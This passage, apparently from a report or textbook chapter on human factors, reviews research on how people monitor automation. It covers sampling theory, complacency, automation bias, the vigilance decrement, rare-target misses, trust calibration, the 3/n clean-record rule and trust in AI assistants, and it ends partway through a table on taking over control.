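The argument is sound but hard to apply. Researchers have to know the probabilities and consequences well enough to calculate an optimum, and they have to record where people look as well as what they detect. They can do both in a laboratory but rarely in a workplace. Even someone who checks often enough can look straight at a faulty reading and fail to take it in.

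### How close people come to the optimum

Some of the earliest experiments on monitoring used the sampling theorem from communications engineering as a standard. Under this theorem, to reconstruct a fluctuating signal, an observer must sample it at least twice as often as its fastest component repeats. If a pointer's fastest swings take two seconds, for example, the observer must look at least once per second. John Senders tested whether people watching several dials follow this rule.

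In an experiment published in 1964, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. The faster a pointer moved, the more often they looked at it, at close to the rate the theorem predicts. In later experiments with six dials, the relationship was much weaker, and people looked at slow dials too often and fast dials too seldom. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) still judged that the results as a whole strongly supported the theory. But they also suggested that people might decide when to look again based on what they last saw. They could not test this because they had not recorded the pointers' positions alongside the eye movements.

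Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated Senders's six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and found the same pattern of looks. The students watched seven 90-second videos and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. By the theorem, the slowest dial needed a look about every 17 seconds and the fastest about every second. With the fast dials in the middle of the screen, the students looked at the slowest dial every 8 seconds and the fastest every 1.8 seconds. With the fast dials mostly at the corners, which required longer eye movements, they looked at the slowest every 4 seconds and the fastest every 2.3 seconds. The layout therefore caused part of what might look like misplaced trust in the fast dials.

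These departures from the theorem may not be mistakes. Someone who can read a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only half as many looks, and by that standard the students looked at the fastest dial about often enough. They also only had to notice crossings, which did not require reconstructing the whole movement. They were two to three times as likely to look at a pointer near the threshold as at one 45 degrees away, which makes sense for this task but would not happen on a fixed schedule.

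Despite the extra looks, the students caught only about half of the crossings, and only 31 percent on the slowest dial. The scoring may explain some of this, because a key press counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing, and the exact moment is hard to judge when a pointer crosses the line slowly. But an experimenter who saw only the missed crossings might have concluded that the students neglected the slowest dial, when in fact they looked at it more than they needed to.

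In *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), participants adjusted a control to follow a randomly varying signal and chose when to take a new reading. They were penalized for each reading and for any mismatch between the signal and the control, so there was an optimal interval between readings. Participants tended to check too often, avoiding long intervals even when these were optimal.

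Moray explains such results by people's poor predictions, which did not make full use of the information they already had. If so, the extra readings may have been partly reasonable, because a person who cannot predict a signal well from its last reading has reason to look again sooner than an ideal observer would. Some later researchers build such limits into the standard itself. For example, *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (Jokinen, 2021) models a driver who divides attention between the road and another task as well as human abilities allow.

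In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) re-examined a claim of complacency using an optimal standard. They modeled a flight simulation in which people did several tasks while automation handled another, and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

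Surprisingly, the optimal schedule in their model is the same however reliable the automation is, but under the rule for finished items, a lower error probability makes each check worth less. Whether researchers judge someone complacent can therefore depend on the costs and probabilities they include in their standard, and two reasonable standards may lead to different judgments of the same person.

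People in these experiments checked too often in some conditions and too seldom in others, so the results do not show a general tendency to check too little. The difference often had more to do with effort or poor prediction than with trust. But the tasks were short, and on the dials something happened every few seconds, so we cannot tell from them how people behave when a system fails once a month.

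### When the numbers mislead

The rule for finished items is only as good as the figures that go into it, and a reviewer rarely knows *p*. An average can be seriously misleading. Suppose the customs tool is equally likely to have an error rate of 0.2 percent or 1.8 percent, depending on whether it handles the firm's products well. The average is 1 percent, so a check with a catch rate of 0.6 is worth $30 and costs $40, and the rule is against checking. But the firm has 10,000 declarations to process. Checking the first 500 would cost only about $5,000 more than it saved, and would usually reveal which kind of tool the firm has. If it turned out to be the worse one, each further check would be worth $54, and checking the other 9,500 would gain $133,000. The early checks pay because they teach the firm something about the tool, a benefit that the rule leaves out. (What a run of clean results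 says about reliability is a subject for the later discussion of trust.)

The rule also treats each item separately, although errors often have a common cause. Suppose declarations come in batches of 100, and the tool misreads a tariff code in 2 percent of batches, making every declaration in those batches wrong. The error probability per item is still 2 percent, so under the rule a reviewer would check all 100. But a reviewer who finds the error once can correct the whole batch, saving $500,000. The first check is then worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $500,000 = $6,000. If the reviewer finds nothing, a second check is worth about $2,400. After six checks with no error found, a seventh is worth only about $25, which is less than it costs, so six checks per batch are enough.

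That calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the error. If the reviewer does not know the correct tariff code, they will miss the error in every declaration. In that case, it would be better to have somebody else check one or two declarations than to have the same person check six.

Rare disasters are the hardest case because few firms have enough records to estimate their probability closely. Suppose an error would cost $10 million, and a check that catches 60% of such errors still costs $40. The check is worth $6 if the probability of the error is one in a million, so the firm should skip it, but $60 if the probability is one in 100,000, so the firm should do it. An average is also the wrong guide for a firm that one such loss would bankrupt, because the firm would not survive to benefit from what it saved by skipping other checks. For losses of this kind,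 a fixed requirement to check is easier to defend than a calculation.

Moray warned that operators are likely to treat very rare events as if they never happened, and that with practice they may stop looking for them altogether because they never find any. He thought computers might help. If operators had to call up each display, the computer could record what they had examined and prompt them when they had not looked at something for a long time.

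## Watching a system that rarely fails

Moray expected operators to stop looking for faults that never turn up, but supervisors of reliable systems also miss failures for other reasons. They may be busy with another task, or their attention may fade during a long watch. Researchers try to separate these causes because each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | What the supervisor does | How it shows in an experiment |
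|---|---|---|
| Competing tasks | Attends to other work and leaves the automation alone | Misses almost disappear when monitoring is the only task |
| Time on watch | Attends less, or becomes less ready to report a problem | Misses increase during the session and fall after a break |
| Rarity | Gives up each search sooner, or wants stronger evidence | Misses increase when failures are rarer, even early in a session |

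### Too much else to do

The best-known experiments on competing tasks used a flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people keep a drifting marker on target with a joystick and pump fuel between tanks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the system missed a malfunction, the person had to notice the abnormal gauge and press a key. The 40 people in the two experiments worked for four half-hour sessions.

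For some people, the automation corrected either 14 of every 16 malfunctions throughout or 9 of every 16 throughout. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. People with constant reliability detected 33 percent of the automation's failures, while people with variable reliability detected 82 percent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

In the other experiment, people only had to watch the gauges. They caught nearly all the failures, whether reliability was constant or variable, so the gauges were easy enough to read and half an hour was not too long to watch them. People who had other tasks and automation of constant reliability still monitored it poorly even when the gauges were in the middle of the screen.

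The constant condition included automation that was consistently bad, so the result does not simply show that people neglect good automation. People may just have no reason to reconsider how closely they watch a system whose reliability never changes. Parasuraman and colleagues described the effect as complacency, but they measured what people missed and did not compare people's checking with an optimal monitor's.

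The automation in these experiments also failed every few minutes, far more often than an autopilot does. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran a study in 1996 in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the people doing all three tasks noticed the failure, and they were less likely to notice it if it came late in the session. Most people who only monitored the engine noticed it.

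In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone looked for complacency and did not find it. Their participants watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours, some with an aid that pointed out aircraft on conflicting paths. The aid failed twice, once early and once late, but people with the aid detected the conflicts about as well as people without it. This was probably because they had no other task to draw them away from the display. With only two failures per person, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

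Competing tasks cannot explain every such failure. In 1999, de Waard and colleagues put drivers in a simulator of an automated highway, where the car steered itself and kept its distance from other traffic. When another car suddenly merged in front and the automation did not respond, about half of the drivers failed to take back control, although they had no other driving task. Some may have seen the car and expected the system to brake, in which case the problem was misplaced trust rather than poor monitoring.

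In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if the cause is competition for attention, because practice with a system that nearly always works mostly teaches people that they can safely attend to something else.

### Following the aid, or its silence

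The engine automation in these experiments did the work itself. When an aid only gives advice, the main concern is automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied this bias in 1999 with 80 students in another simulated flight. Half had an aid that told them when an event needed a response and what to do. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always correct and the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

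The aid was silent on six events that needed a response. Students with the aid responded to only 59 percent of these, compared with 97 percent for students who had no aid. Failing to act because an aid gives no warning is an error of omission. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 65 percent of the time. Following wrong advice like this is an error of commission. (Approving an AI coding agent's dangerous command is a similar mistake, which the later discussion of agents covers.)

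An error of omission looks much like complacency, since a person who does not look at the gauges will miss the event. An error of commission is harder to explain by inattention alone, because the aid's instruction draws attention to the problem. Some people follow the instruction without checking it. But in later experiments by Manzey's group, some participants followed a wrong diagnosis even after opening all the readings that would have shown it was wrong. They had apparently looked at the contrary evidence without taking it in or giving it enough weight.

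Professional pilots made the same kinds of error. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, a message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. All the pilots who received the message shut the engine down. About two-thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire, though there had been none, so an investigator who relied on their accounts would have concluded that they had checked the other instruments.

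Skitka and colleagues then tested several remedies. Making students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced both kinds of error, but making them accountable for something else, such as fast responses, did not. Training that explained automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, and a general instruction to verify the aid's advice made little difference. This pattern is plausible, because people who have learned to doubt the aid's advice can do so when it gives advice, but they have no cue to start checking when it gives none.

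Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. Two people who rely on the same aid are not independent checks, especially if each expects the other to be watching. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) raise the same concern about teams that monitor AI systems, where each member may assume that a colleague or the AI will catch a failure. They note that very little research exists on such teams.

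### Attention that fades during a watch

Psychologists studied fading attention long before they studied automation. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed faint signals towards the end of a watch. He had people watch a pointer that jumped one step every second around a blank clock face. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

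Researchers call this drop in detection the vigilance decrement. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, Mackworth reduced or removed the decrement by interrupting the watch with a telephone call, giving people a half-hour break, or telling them how they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

Since the 1960s, researchers have mainly disputed what changes during the watch. People may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, which would lower their sensitivity, measured by *d*′. Or they may tell the two apart as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting a signal, which researchers call a stricter criterion.

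The false-alarm rate helps to distinguish a loss of sensitivity (*d*′) from a change in the criterion for reporting a signal. Suppose an observer starts by detecting 84 percent of signals and giving false alarms on 16 percent of non-signals, so that *d*′ is about 2. An hour later, the observer detects only 69 percent of signals. If the false-alarm rate has also fallen, to 7 percent, *d*′ is still about 2 and only the criterion has changed. If the false-alarm rate is still 16 percent, *d*′ has fallen to about 1.5, and the observer has become worse at telling signals from non-signals.

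The two explanations suggest different remedies. A supervisor with a stricter criterion still sees the doubtful readings but dismisses them, so an employer could reduce misses by penalizing false alarms less. If the supervisor's sensitivity has fallen, the same policy would mostly produce more false alarms, and the supervisor would need a clearer display or a rest.

Researchers have disagreed about whether a stricter criterion or lost sensitivity is the right explanation. Most studies up to the 1970s found a stricter criterion, with lost sensitivity mainly in fast-paced tasks where people had to compare each item with one they remembered. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them. But in 2016, Thomson and colleagues objected that many modern tasks are too short or too easy to produce many false alarms. If false alarms start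 near zero, they cannot fall much further, so a stricter criterion mainly reduces detections and looks like lost sensitivity.

To test this, Thomson and colleagues had people respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included some names of animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers compared only these names with the targets, they found that people's criterion for responding became stricter over time but their sensitivity did not fall.

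People's attention also sometimes lapses completely. Someone who daydreams for a minute makes neither detections nor false alarms, which can look like a change in both sensitivity and criterion. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* used a task in which people judged the distance between two small marks, which let the researchers measure how often people missed even obvious cases. The decline came from a stricter criterion, lapses of attention and changes in how people guessed, not from lost sensitivity. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the decline to the criterion. But the 2025 review considers it unwarranted to rule out lost sensitivity in every situation, and at least one study that allowed for lapses still found some loss of sensitivity.

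Most of these tasks involved small differences in size, brightness or sound. Supervisors more often have to judge what information means, and the decline is less consistent on such tasks. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, showed people four three-digit readings every second and a half and asked them to judge from the average whether their source was normal or abnormal. Between the first and last four minutes, lapses increased, but people also got better at estimating the average. These changes partly canceled out, so performance changed little. One set in five was abnormal, so the result may not hold when failures are rare.

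### Is there a fixed limit?

Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) that biology makes perfect vigilance impossible, even with training. They cite evidence that attention rises and falls several times a second, that the brain's attention networks fluctuate, and that even elite soldiers and experienced meditators have lapses. In studies, lifeguards became worse at detecting drowning swimmers within ten minutes, regardless of experience.

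The evidence supports this claim, but the claim is weaker than it sounds. An employer can accept imperfect vigilance but needs to know how many failures a supervisor will miss after ten minutes or an hour. Rapid fluctuations in attention cannot be used to predict that number, because a fault that stays on a display for several seconds lasts through many fluctuations.

In their 2026 paper, Sharpe and colleagues are more cautious and call the existence of a hard limit an open empirical question. They also accept that motivation has a modest effect, and that caffeine and the stimulant modafinil can substantially reduce the decline. In experiments on motivation, continuous rewards improved overall performance without slowing its decline, while motivating instructions did slow it. These effects make it hard to call the limit fixed, although nothing so far has eliminated lapses.

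Sharpe and colleagues also cite a review that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear and other work, often with a partial eta squared above 0.70. They conclude that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. But partial eta squared leaves out variation from other sources, such as stable differences between people. If everyone's detection rate fell from 90 to 88 percent, the figure could be very high even though the loss was small. The figure shows how consistent the decline was, but someone planning shifts also needs to know how large it was.

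They consider watching automation for rare failures perhaps the worst job for human attention, and point out that AI tools for radiology, triage and intensive care create more of this work. They expect people to disengage further as these tools become more reliable. Their practical advice is to rotate people between tasks, which would be sensible whether attention declines because of a fixed biological limit or because of boredom.

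### The trouble with rare targets

People can also miss rare things when they are fresh and have only one task. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools among other objects. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one picture in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They also gave up faster when tools were rare, often before they could have searched the picture properly.

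Some of these misses were hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their previous answer. But Wolfe's group later found that people searching simulated baggage X-rays still often missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Radiologists also missed 30 percent of the cancers when Wolfe's group slipped test mammograms into the normal workload of a clinic, where cancer is rare. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

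When signals are rare, people seem to miss more of them partly because they require stronger evidence before reporting one. In a 1969 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked whether one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2 to 36 percent. When larger disks were more common, people detected more of them but also gave more false alarms, as would be expected if they had become more willing to say yes.

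Some of the vigilance decrement may also come from people learning how often to expect a signal, rather than from fading attention. In 1978 Craig reanalyzed 30 studies and found that people tended to start by reporting more signals than there were. As they learned how rare the signals were, they reported fewer, and so detected fewer. If so, a long practice session at the real signal rate would reduce the decline, but only because people would be less ready to report a signal from the start.

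Automation creates this problem by removing the common errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 invoices contain an error, and a reviewer's miss rates match those in Wolfe's first experiment. Working alone, the reviewer misses 16 of the errors. If a program corrects 90 of them before the review, only 10 remain, or one in a hundred invoices, and the reviewer misses 3. The reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 84 to 70 percent, but far fewer errors get through. Rarity alone is therefore a poor argument against using the program, but it does mean that the reviewer can't be assumed to still catch 84 percent.

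### Does "complacency" explain anything?

In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is a folk model, an everyday label that sounds like a scientific explanation. An investigator says that an operator missed a failure because of complacency, but the only evidence of complacency is the missed failure. Defining complacency as overconfidence or self-satisfaction replaces one label with another. Dekker and Hollnagel also complained that such a vague idea fits almost any accident, so no observation can prove it wrong. Moray and Inagaki, as quoted by Aerossurance, had already objected that the label blames the operator.

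Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that complacency, like mental workload and situation awareness, is a useful scientific concept supported by a large body of evidence. Researchers can predict when it will occur and measure it separately from missed failures, for example by recording where people look. If people using automation of constant reliability had missed just as many failures when monitoring was their only task, the explanation based on competing tasks would have been wrong.

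An experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, also from 2008, shows how to avoid the circular reasoning. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The experimenters worked out which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis and recorded which ones each participant opened. Someone who opened too few was complacent by this standard, even if the diagnosis was correct. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more readings, but not all of them.

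Dekker and Hollnagel are right to criticize investigators who infer complacency from an accident, but their criticism applies much less to experiments that measure checking directly. An investigator can avoid this mistake by asking what the operator should have checked, what they did check, and what else they had to do at the time.

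## Keeping trust in line with reliability

An operator who knows what to check may still skip the check because the system seems dependable. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude that involves vulnerability as well as uncertainty. Vulnerability matters because people don't need trust to use a tool whose failure wouldn't affect them.

In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but other things also affect whether the person relies on it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Researchers who see only whether someone used a system therefore can't tell how much that person trusted it.

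### Three tests of good trust

Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Suppose an AI tool listens to medical consultations, then writes notes and drafts prescriptions in equal numbers. If 99 percent of the notes are correct but only 85 percent of the prescriptions are, its overall reliability is 92 percent.

If a tool gets 99 percent of notes and 85 percent of prescriptions right, and 92 percent overall, a doctor who expects 92 percent of everything to be correct has well-calibrated trust in the tool as a whole. But this trust lacks functional specificity, meaning that it does not distinguish between the tool's functions. The doctor will over-trust the prescriptions and waste time checking the notes. A second doctor, who expects 93 percent of notes and 91 percent of prescriptions to be correct, knows which are riskier but has poor resolution, because a 14-point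 difference in reliability produces only a 2-point difference in trust. A third doctor gets both figures right, but still expects 85 percent of prescriptions to be correct after an update lowers the true figure to 70 percent. This trust lacks temporal specificity, meaning that it does not follow changes over time.

A hospital that asked its doctors only how much they trusted the tool overall would miss the first two problems, because both doctors' average trust is exactly right.

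### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three ways the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without enough regard for how people will perform, leaving operators with whatever the machine does not do. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse.

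Lee and See give examples of too much trust in automation and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the problem is when setting an alarm's sensitivity. In the earlier example of the scan tool, only one flag in nine was correct. A radiologist might understandably learn to ignore the flags, but would then lose the tool's help with real bleeds.

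People also reject automation because they overrate themselves. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which the automation reproduced each person's performance exactly, yet people had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

Under-trust is not necessarily safer than over-trust, because skeptics may not monitor automation any better. *Experimental Investigation of Relationship between Complacency and Tendency to Use Automation System* (Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues, 2012) found no sign that they did in 35 students. The students first chose between automatic and manual steering as the quality of each varied, then watched an automatic system steer while they searched for letters on the same screen. When the search was demanding and the steering failed suddenly, students who had preferred manual control reacted more slowly (the correlation between choosing automation and reaction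 time was −0.49). This is weak evidence that skeptics are worse monitors, because each student met only one such failure, reactions took about a second on average, and no relationship appeared with easier searches or gradual failures.

### How trust falls and recovers

Much of what researchers know about changes in trust comes from simulated process plants. Lee's 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, supervised by Neville Moray, reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. Operators could use the plant's three automatic controllers or take over by hand, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

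Faults reduced trust over several trials instead of all at once. Lee and See describe the pattern as exponential, with the largest change first and smaller ones afterwards. A simple version of such a model is

new trust = old trust + *k* × (warranted trust − old trust),

where warranted trust is the level that current performance justifies and *k* is the share of the gap that closes in each trial. Suppose *k* is 0.3, trust starts at 90 out of 100, and a fault lowers the warranted level to 50. Trust falls to 78, then 70, then 64. If an engineer then repairs the fault, trust is still only 81 after three more trials. The same slowness makes the operator trust the controller too much during the fault and too little after the repair.

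The real operators' trust did not recover fully even when reliability improved. One likely reason is that operators who switch to manual control no longer see how the automatic controller performs, so they can't tell that it has improved. This is less of a problem with aids that only display information, because people can watch them without relying on them.

Whether operators used the automation also depended on their self-confidence. They tended to choose manual control when they had little trust in the controller and high confidence in themselves, and automatic control when the reverse was true. Lee's model of trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variance in controller use. The biases contribute to that fit, so the figure does not measure the influence of trust alone. Lee and See describe a similar effect with a car navigation aid. Its errors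 reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were more confident that they knew the way.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's performance. Distrust spread from one function of a component to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. The predictability of a fault mattered as well as its size. According to Lee and See's summary, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant error, presumably because operators can learn to correct for a constant one.

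These findings may not be universal. FORRT's catalog of replications lists a 2021 attempt to repeat the simulated pasteurizer work from *Trust in automation. Part II* as failed, because the data did not show the original patterns. Trust in machines may also work differently from trust in people. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) had operators delegate control of a pump to the same automatic controller, but told some of them that another person was running it. Trust was more closely related to delegation when operators knew that the controller was a machine.

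### What a clean record justifies

Supervisors often trust a system because they have seen no errors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) warns surgeons against inferring too much from such a record. If none of *n* patients has had a complication, and *n* is more than 30, the risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval.

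The rule follows from the probability of finding no errors. If each item has an error with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* items are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. At any higher error rate, the chance of finding no errors would be below 5 percent. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies the rule to a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages. The proofreader can conclude only that fewer than 15 percent of pages contain one.

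The rule assumes that a check finds every error, which is rarely true of a human reviewer. The following extension is an illustration, not a published result. With a catch rate of *d*, each check reveals an error with probability *p* × *d*, so the upper limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *d*).

| Clean checks (*n*) | Every error caught (*d* = 1) | *d* = 0.6 | *d* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 3% | below 5% | below 7.5% |
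| 300 | below 1% | below 1.7% | below 2.5% |
| 1,000 | below 0.3% | below 0.5% | below 0.75% |

Only checked items count toward *n*. If a tool has produced 10,000 reports and a reviewer has checked 100 of them, *n* is 100. A lack of complaints is at best a very poor check. If customers would notice and report only one error in fifty, 1,000 reports without a complaint provide no more evidence than 20 perfect checks.

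The formula also assumes that the reviewer picks items at random and that errors are independent. A hundred error-free customs declarations from one batch are weak evidence about the next batch, which may use a different tariff code. If the vendor updates the tool, the old record may no longer apply.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should combine a clean record with what they knew beforehand, and that treating the upper limit as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions later. In the earlier customs example, the firm knew that the tool's error rate was either 0.2 or 1.8 percent, with equal probability. After 100 clean checks with a catch rate of 0.6, the formula gives an upper limit of 5 percent, which the firm already knew was too high. Bayes' rule, which combines the earlier knowledge with the new evidence, raises the probability that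 the firm has the better version from 50 to 72 percent and lowers the expected error rate from 1 to about 0.64 percent. The formula is most useful when a firm knows little about a tool beyond its record.

### How trust outruns checking

Lee and See point out that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even if faults occur. The clean-record calculation shows how this can happen with no change in the system. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 reports a month, always with errors in 2 percent of them, and its reviewer gradually relaxes. On average, the results would be:

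| Month | Reports checked | Catch rate | Errors found | Errors missed | Errors found per 1,000 reports produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.6 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 250 | 0.6 | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 0.4 |

The reviewer finds fewer errors each month, concludes that the tool is improving, and checks even less. By the fourth month the tool seems fifteen times better than in the first, although it makes just as many errors.

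The reviewer's first mistake is to divide the errors found by the number of reports produced instead of the number checked. With this corrected, the measured error rate still drops from 1.2 to 0.8 percent because the catch rate has also fallen. Dividing by the catch rate as well gives the true error rate, which is 2 percent every month.

Experiments support parts of this loop. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and Lee found that they looked more often at controllers they distrusted. But neither finding shows that less checking then increases trust, and Muir and Moray report that trust generally changed little with experience. Monitoring a reliable system less may also be a sensible use of time. The full loop is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation of growing over-trust.

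### Trust in AI over repeated use

Recent work on AI suggests that over-trust may not need time to develop. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions on physics, logic, probability and facts, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. The researchers then tested whether it could change the student's answer in the fifth.

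When students saw the correct answer after every conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded 95 percent of them, one that had been right half the time persuaded 80 percent, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61 percent. In a second experiment, students did not see the correct answers, so they could not tell how accurate the assistant had been, and the three assistants persuaded them at nearly the same rate (90, 88 and 89 percent).

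The final question in those experiments was one the student had been unsure about. In a third experiment with 420 students, the final question was one they had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback on the earlier questions, 67 percent gave in to an assistant that had been helpful and 21 percent to one that had been unhelpful. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

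Jones and colleagues had expected students to distrust the assistant until it proved reliable. Instead, students relied on it heavily from the start, and without feedback their reliance stayed about the same. A possible explanation from Lee and See is that people who have not yet seen a system perform may trust it because of what its designers say it is for. Operators in Muir and Moray's experiments who read a description of the automation's purpose also began with high trust.

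When asked how often the assistant had been wrong, the students in the second experiment gave the unhelpful assistant a 4 on a seven-point scale and the helpful one a 3. They had some idea that the unhelpful one was less accurate but followed its advice just as readily, which is another reason to measure trust and reliance separately.

The study has clear limits. Each student had five short conversations in one session. The researchers had instructed the assistant to persuade, even with false information, and unlike ordinary assistants, it was wrong every time. But an assistant that is always wrong should be easier to catch than one that is occasionally wrong, and without feedback the students kept following it.

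Trust in AI can also fall with experience. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, participants' trust declined over 15 examples. The decline was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for differences in what they had told participants about the system's limitations. They could not reliably determine whether the decline brought trust closer to the system's actual reliability.

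There is little evidence from longer periods. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German university over about six months. The share of participants using AI daily rose from 52 to 96 percent, while participants became less confident that they could verify answers to difficult problems. This would fit with reliance growing faster than the ability to check. But each survey had only 21 to 36 participants, who were not all the same people each time, and the researchers did no statistical tests, so the change may partly reflect who took part.

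*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most studies last a single session. It cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time although they recognized its imperfections. They may have over-trusted it, or they may have sensibly trusted it after learning which imperfections mattered. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare the professionals' trust with the system's reliability on each kind of task. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) concludes that researchers still know little about how, in everyday use, people adjust their trust when language models make things up.

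### Breaking the loop

The loop breaks when evidence of errors reaches the supervisor whether or not they choose to look. Jones and colleagues supplied such evidence by showing students the correct answers. At work it might come from a customs office that rejects a declaration, or from a second reviewer who checks a fixed share of items chosen at random. The share has to stay fixed when trust rises, because otherwise the evidence dries up just as it becomes most useful. (The later discussion of improving checks covers other methods.)

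Doing the job by hand for a while may also help. Lee and See describe a 1996 flight simulation in which people took over monitoring the engine gauges from the automation for ten minutes. Afterwards they were substantially better at detecting the automation's failures.

A conspicuous failure also interrupts the loop, but it does harm before anyone learns from it, and it may lead to disuse. Silent defects do not interrupt the loop, because nobody connects them with a particular report until much later, if ever.

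A manager can often spot over-trust from ordinary records. Checks may have become fewer or shorter although nobody has measured the tool's reliability again, or customers and colleagues may keep finding errors in work that a reviewer approved. Other warning signs are a reviewer who cuts checks equally on every kind of task after good results on only one, or who checks no more than before after a major update. For AI agents, a rising share of automatically approved actions is also a warning sign.

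A reviewer can check less without over-trusting a tool if its measured reliability has risen enough to justify the change. In the earlier customs example, a check stopped being worth its $40 cost when the error probability fell below about 1.3 percent. With a catch rate of 0.6, the firm would need about 375 clean checks to bring the upper limit on the error probability down to that level. A reviewer who finds no errors in 375 randomly chosen declarations therefore has good reason to stop. If the reviewer stops after only 50, they may be right about the tool, but the record supports only an upper limit of 10 percent.

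The firm should still check a few declarations in case the tool gets worse. If it checks 20 a week and the error rate jumps to 10 percent, it has a 71 percent chance of finding an error within the first week. If the rate rises only to 2 percent, the chance is 21 percent a week, so the firm could easily go a month without noticing.

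## Taking over when the automation fails

A pilot or plant operator has to take over while the process is still running, whereas a firm that finds its customs tool has become less accurate can stop using it and correct the declarations later. Taking over requires five steps, and automation can make each of them harder.

| Step | What the person has to do | How automation can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
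| Notice | See that something is wrong | It compensates for a growing fault until it no longer can |
| Understand | Work out the state of the process and of the automation | The person has not followed recent events, and no message gives the cause |
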